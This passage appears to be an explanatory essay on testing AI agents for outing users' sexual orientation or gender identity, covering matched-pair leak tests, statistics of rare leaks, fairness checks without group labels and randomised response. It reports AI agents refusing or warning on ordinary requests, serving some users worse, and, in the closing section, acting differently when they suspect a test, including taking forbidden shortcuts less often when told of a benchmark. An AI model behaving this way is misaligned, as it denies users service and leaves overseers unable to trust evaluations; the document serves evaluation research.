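- If every user is a man, the judge may pick up the partner's gender without learning anything about orientation as such. Half the users should be women, for whom Danielle is the same-sex partner.
- One pair of names is too few, because an agent may treat Daniel and Danielle differently for reasons such as length. The tester should use many pairs that suggest the same age and background.
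- Ten runs of 40 tasks do not amount to 400 independent pairs. If the agent behaved the same way in all ten runs, the standard error would be about 8 points, and 55% would mean nothing.
- The judge should see only what the unwanted recipient would see. The hotel needs the partner's name, so including its booking form would produce a perfect score and no information.

A score of 50% shows only that this judge could not tell. A mother whose son has a flatmate called Daniel can infer far more from "Lisbon with D." than a stranger can, so the judge should have the same background knowledge as her.

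A similar test works for gender identity. In one mailbox, a colleague's signature changes from Alexander to Alexandra. In the other, a colleague named Alexandra changes her surname after a wedding. The agent drafts a note to the team in both cases, and the judge guesses from the note which change took place.

*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) turns this kind of test into a training method. It creates "twin worlds" that share a task and differ only in private details the task does not require. An observer who sees what a merchant would see tries to tell the worlds apart. The agent's reward is its success at the task minus a measure of how strongly its behaviour indicates which world it is in. This method does not require anyone to list forbidden words or the ways private details could leak.

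With an open model, Qwen3-32B, this method cut the observer's advantage from 80.9 to 3.1 and raised task success from 58.6 to 83.8. On the usual definition of advantage, the observer guessed right about 52% of the time, down from about 90%. A rival method that based its reward only on the agent's search queries left the advantage at 86.3. Agents in the experiment also leaked information through vaguer wording, which a judge looking for disclosures missed. Replacing "with Daniel" with "with someone special" would be such a leak if the agent never did the same for "with Danielle".

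An agent that passes such tests on its own may still fail when other agents are present. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to reveal sensitive attributes after seeing other agents do so. If a friend's assistant opens a group chat by announcing who is dating whom, Sam's assistant may treat such disclosures as normal. A test with a single request would miss this effect.

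### Rare leaks

The judge's guesses are a poor way to detect rare leaks. If an agent names the partner in 2% of tasks and reveals nothing in the rest, the judge will be right 51% of the time. The tester would need 10,000 pairs to put that score two standard errors above chance.

It is better to count leaks that anyone would recognise, but a count of zero does not mean the rate is zero. An agent with a 1% chance of leaking on each independent task has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a leak (0.99³⁰⁰).

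If an agent leaks nothing in n trials, its true leak rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, which is still too high for someone who uses the agent every day.

To keep the chance of even one leak below 5% over 1,000 occasions, an agent would need a leak rate of about 1 in 20,000. Showing this would take almost 60,000 trials without a leak. An automated test can run that many, but a person could not check them all. The result would also apply only to tasks like those in the test, so trials with calendar entries would not show what the agent does with a forwarded email.

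### Refusing too much and serving some users worse

An agent can pass all of these tests by refusing to help, so testers also need requests that the agent should fulfil. Some can be single questions, such as why a British court convicted Alan Turing. Others work better in pairs. For example, one man asks for help with an anniversary card to his husband, and another asks for the same card to his wife. If the agent refuses the first request more often, or adds a warning to its reply, it is treating an ordinary marriage as a sensitive subject.

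Worse service may be harder to notice than refusals, which are easy to count. The agent might book a less suitable table for two men or give up sooner when a website rejects their form. To check for this, the tester can have the agent do the same tasks for Daniel's partner and Danielle's partner, remove the names and pronouns from the results, and ask graders to mark each result as a success or a failure.

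Suppose the agent succeeds in 92% of 400 tasks for Danielle's partner and 88% for Daniel's. In most pairs, both versions have the same result, so only the pairs that differ can show which couple the agent favours. Say only the Danielle version succeeds in 30 pairs, and only the Daniel version in 14. If the agent treated both couples alike, these 44 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Although the gap is only four points, this is good evidence that the agent serves Daniel's partner worse.

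*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) cites one such test on people, in which graders scored CVs significantly lower when they included items associated with being queer than when the same CVs omitted them. A model trained on past hiring decisions could easily copy this pattern. The paper also describes a system for detecting abusive language that rated drag queens about as offensive as white supremacists, partly because it associated words like "gay" and "lesbian" with abuse. These examples are old, and current agents may do better or worse.

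An average can hide such failures. Tomasev and colleagues describe a medical model built to identify patients who would benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. On validation data, it identified 46.4% of future HIV cases among men and none among women.

Serving users equally well can mean giving them different information. In the earlier Dakar example, an agent that left out the warning about Senegalese law in order to treat both couples alike would have served Daniel's partner badly, because the warning is useful to him. The leak test checks whether other people can tell the two users apart, and the service test checks whether both users got what they needed. An agent can pass both tests, for example by waiting until Daniel's partner has told it about Daniel and then showing the warning only to him.

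### Fairness checks without a list of gay users

Testers choose the sexual orientation of the users they invent. But to learn whether real gay or transgender users get worse service, a company would have to know which users belong to these groups, and the rules on inference and storage are meant to keep it from knowing that.

Tomasev and colleagues call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics". Most methods for checking whether software is fair compare its results across groups, so they need a record of each person's group. Often no record of sexual orientation exists, either because nobody asked or because asking would have endangered people or broken the law. The researchers add that some of these characteristics may be impossible to measure properly, since people's identities can change over time and between settings.

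A company could test how well its agent serves gay users by having the agent guess who is gay. Tomasev and colleagues describe a similar approach in health care, where software identifies patients' sexual orientation or gender identity from clinical notes to check the quality of their care. The software was meant to help patients, but it could out those who had never told their doctors. Guessing is also a poor way to test the agent, because if it picks out gay users by stereotype, the company will learn only how well it serves users who fit the stereotype.

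Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* (2026) describes the same dilemma. The organisation, which brings companies and civil society groups together, has written guidelines on collecting demographic data for fairness checks, with advice from seven equity experts. It lists three risks: putting people in categories that erase their identities, reusing their data for other purposes, and failing to keep the data secure. As an example of what happens when a company loses people's trust, it reports that far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status on the app after Grindr shared this information with analytics firms.

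That leaves three sources of data that do not require guessing.

| Source | What the tester learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personas | How the agent treats users whose attributes the tester chose | Invented mailboxes may lack the odd and revealing details of real ones |
| Volunteers who join a study | How the agent handles real accounts | People with most to hide are least likely to join |
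| An optional question to all users | How service differs in everyday use | Many will not answer, and the answers form a list of gay users |

Testers should use synthetic personas first, because a leak of invented data can't out anyone. EU law's exception for using sensitive personal data to correct bias also applies only where synthetic or anonymised data would not work. But testers decide what an invented gay man's mailbox contains, and if they fill it with stereotypes such as Pride tickets and Britney Spears, the test will only show how the agent handles those stereotypes.

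A study could correct that by letting volunteers run the test on their own devices and send back only the scores, so that the company never receives their mail.

The optional question covers the most people but gives the most misleading results. Tomasev and colleagues warn that people who identify themselves may be only a fraction of the community. Suppose a service has 5,000 gay users, and 2,000 of them say so. If the agent succeeds in 90% of tasks for those 2,000 and 80% for the 3,000 who don't, the company will report a 90% success rate for gay users, but the true rate is 84%.

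Even a small share of careless answers can distort the results. If 1% of the 95,000 straight users tick the wrong box, by mistake or as a joke, they add 950 people to the group recorded as gay. Almost a third of that group would then be straight, and any difference in service would look smaller than it is.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, protects people who answer. Each person asked whether they are gay secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second coin decide their answer. A "yes" may therefore come from the coin, so it doesn't prove that the person is gay. But 75% of gay people would say yes, compared with 25% of straight people, so a "yes" still raises the chance that someone is gay from 5% to about 14%. The technique also makes unequal service harder to detect. A ten-point gap in service between gay and straight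 users would shrink to about one point between those who said yes and those who said no, so the company would need a very large number of answers.

Tomasev and colleagues describe ways to train a model, without group labels, to do well for whichever group it serves worst. This could help gay users if they are among the worst served, but the company still would not know whether they were.

### Agents that suspect a test

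All these tests assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does for Sam. That assumption is getting weaker as models become better at recognising tests. A developer might instead try to catch leaks in real use by having another model watch the agent's actions and reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted on 2 December 2026, describes this as typical practice. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

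A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where the suspicion did change its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

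Telling a model that it is being tested seems to affect some models more than others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

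*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where they met warnings or restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual objective raised its score, and telling it a wrong objective lowered it.

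In a test of outing, a mailbox with one conspicuous secret can make the test recognisable. A model that recognises a privacy test will keep the secret, and the matched pairs won't reveal the problem because the model can be equally careful with Daniel and Danielle. A model that treats it as a test of thoroughness may instead copy everything into the calendar and look worse than it is. The tester can measure this effect by running the same pairs twice more, once with a line that describes them as a test of privacy and once with a line about thoroughness. If the leak rate changes a lot, none of the three rates reliably predicts what will happen to Sam.

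More realistic tests would help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would have continued them. Because the conversations come from ordinary use, they give the model fewer cues that it is being tested. But OpenAI acknowledges that it usually cannot share users' private conversations with outside researchers, so only the company can run these tests.

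A tester might get around this by copying a volunteer's mailbox, changing the partner's name from Daniel to Danielle throughout the copy, and running the same tasks on both. The mailboxes would look real because nearly all of their contents are real. The tester would have to ask permission from the volunteer, Daniel, and everyone else who wrote to the volunteer.
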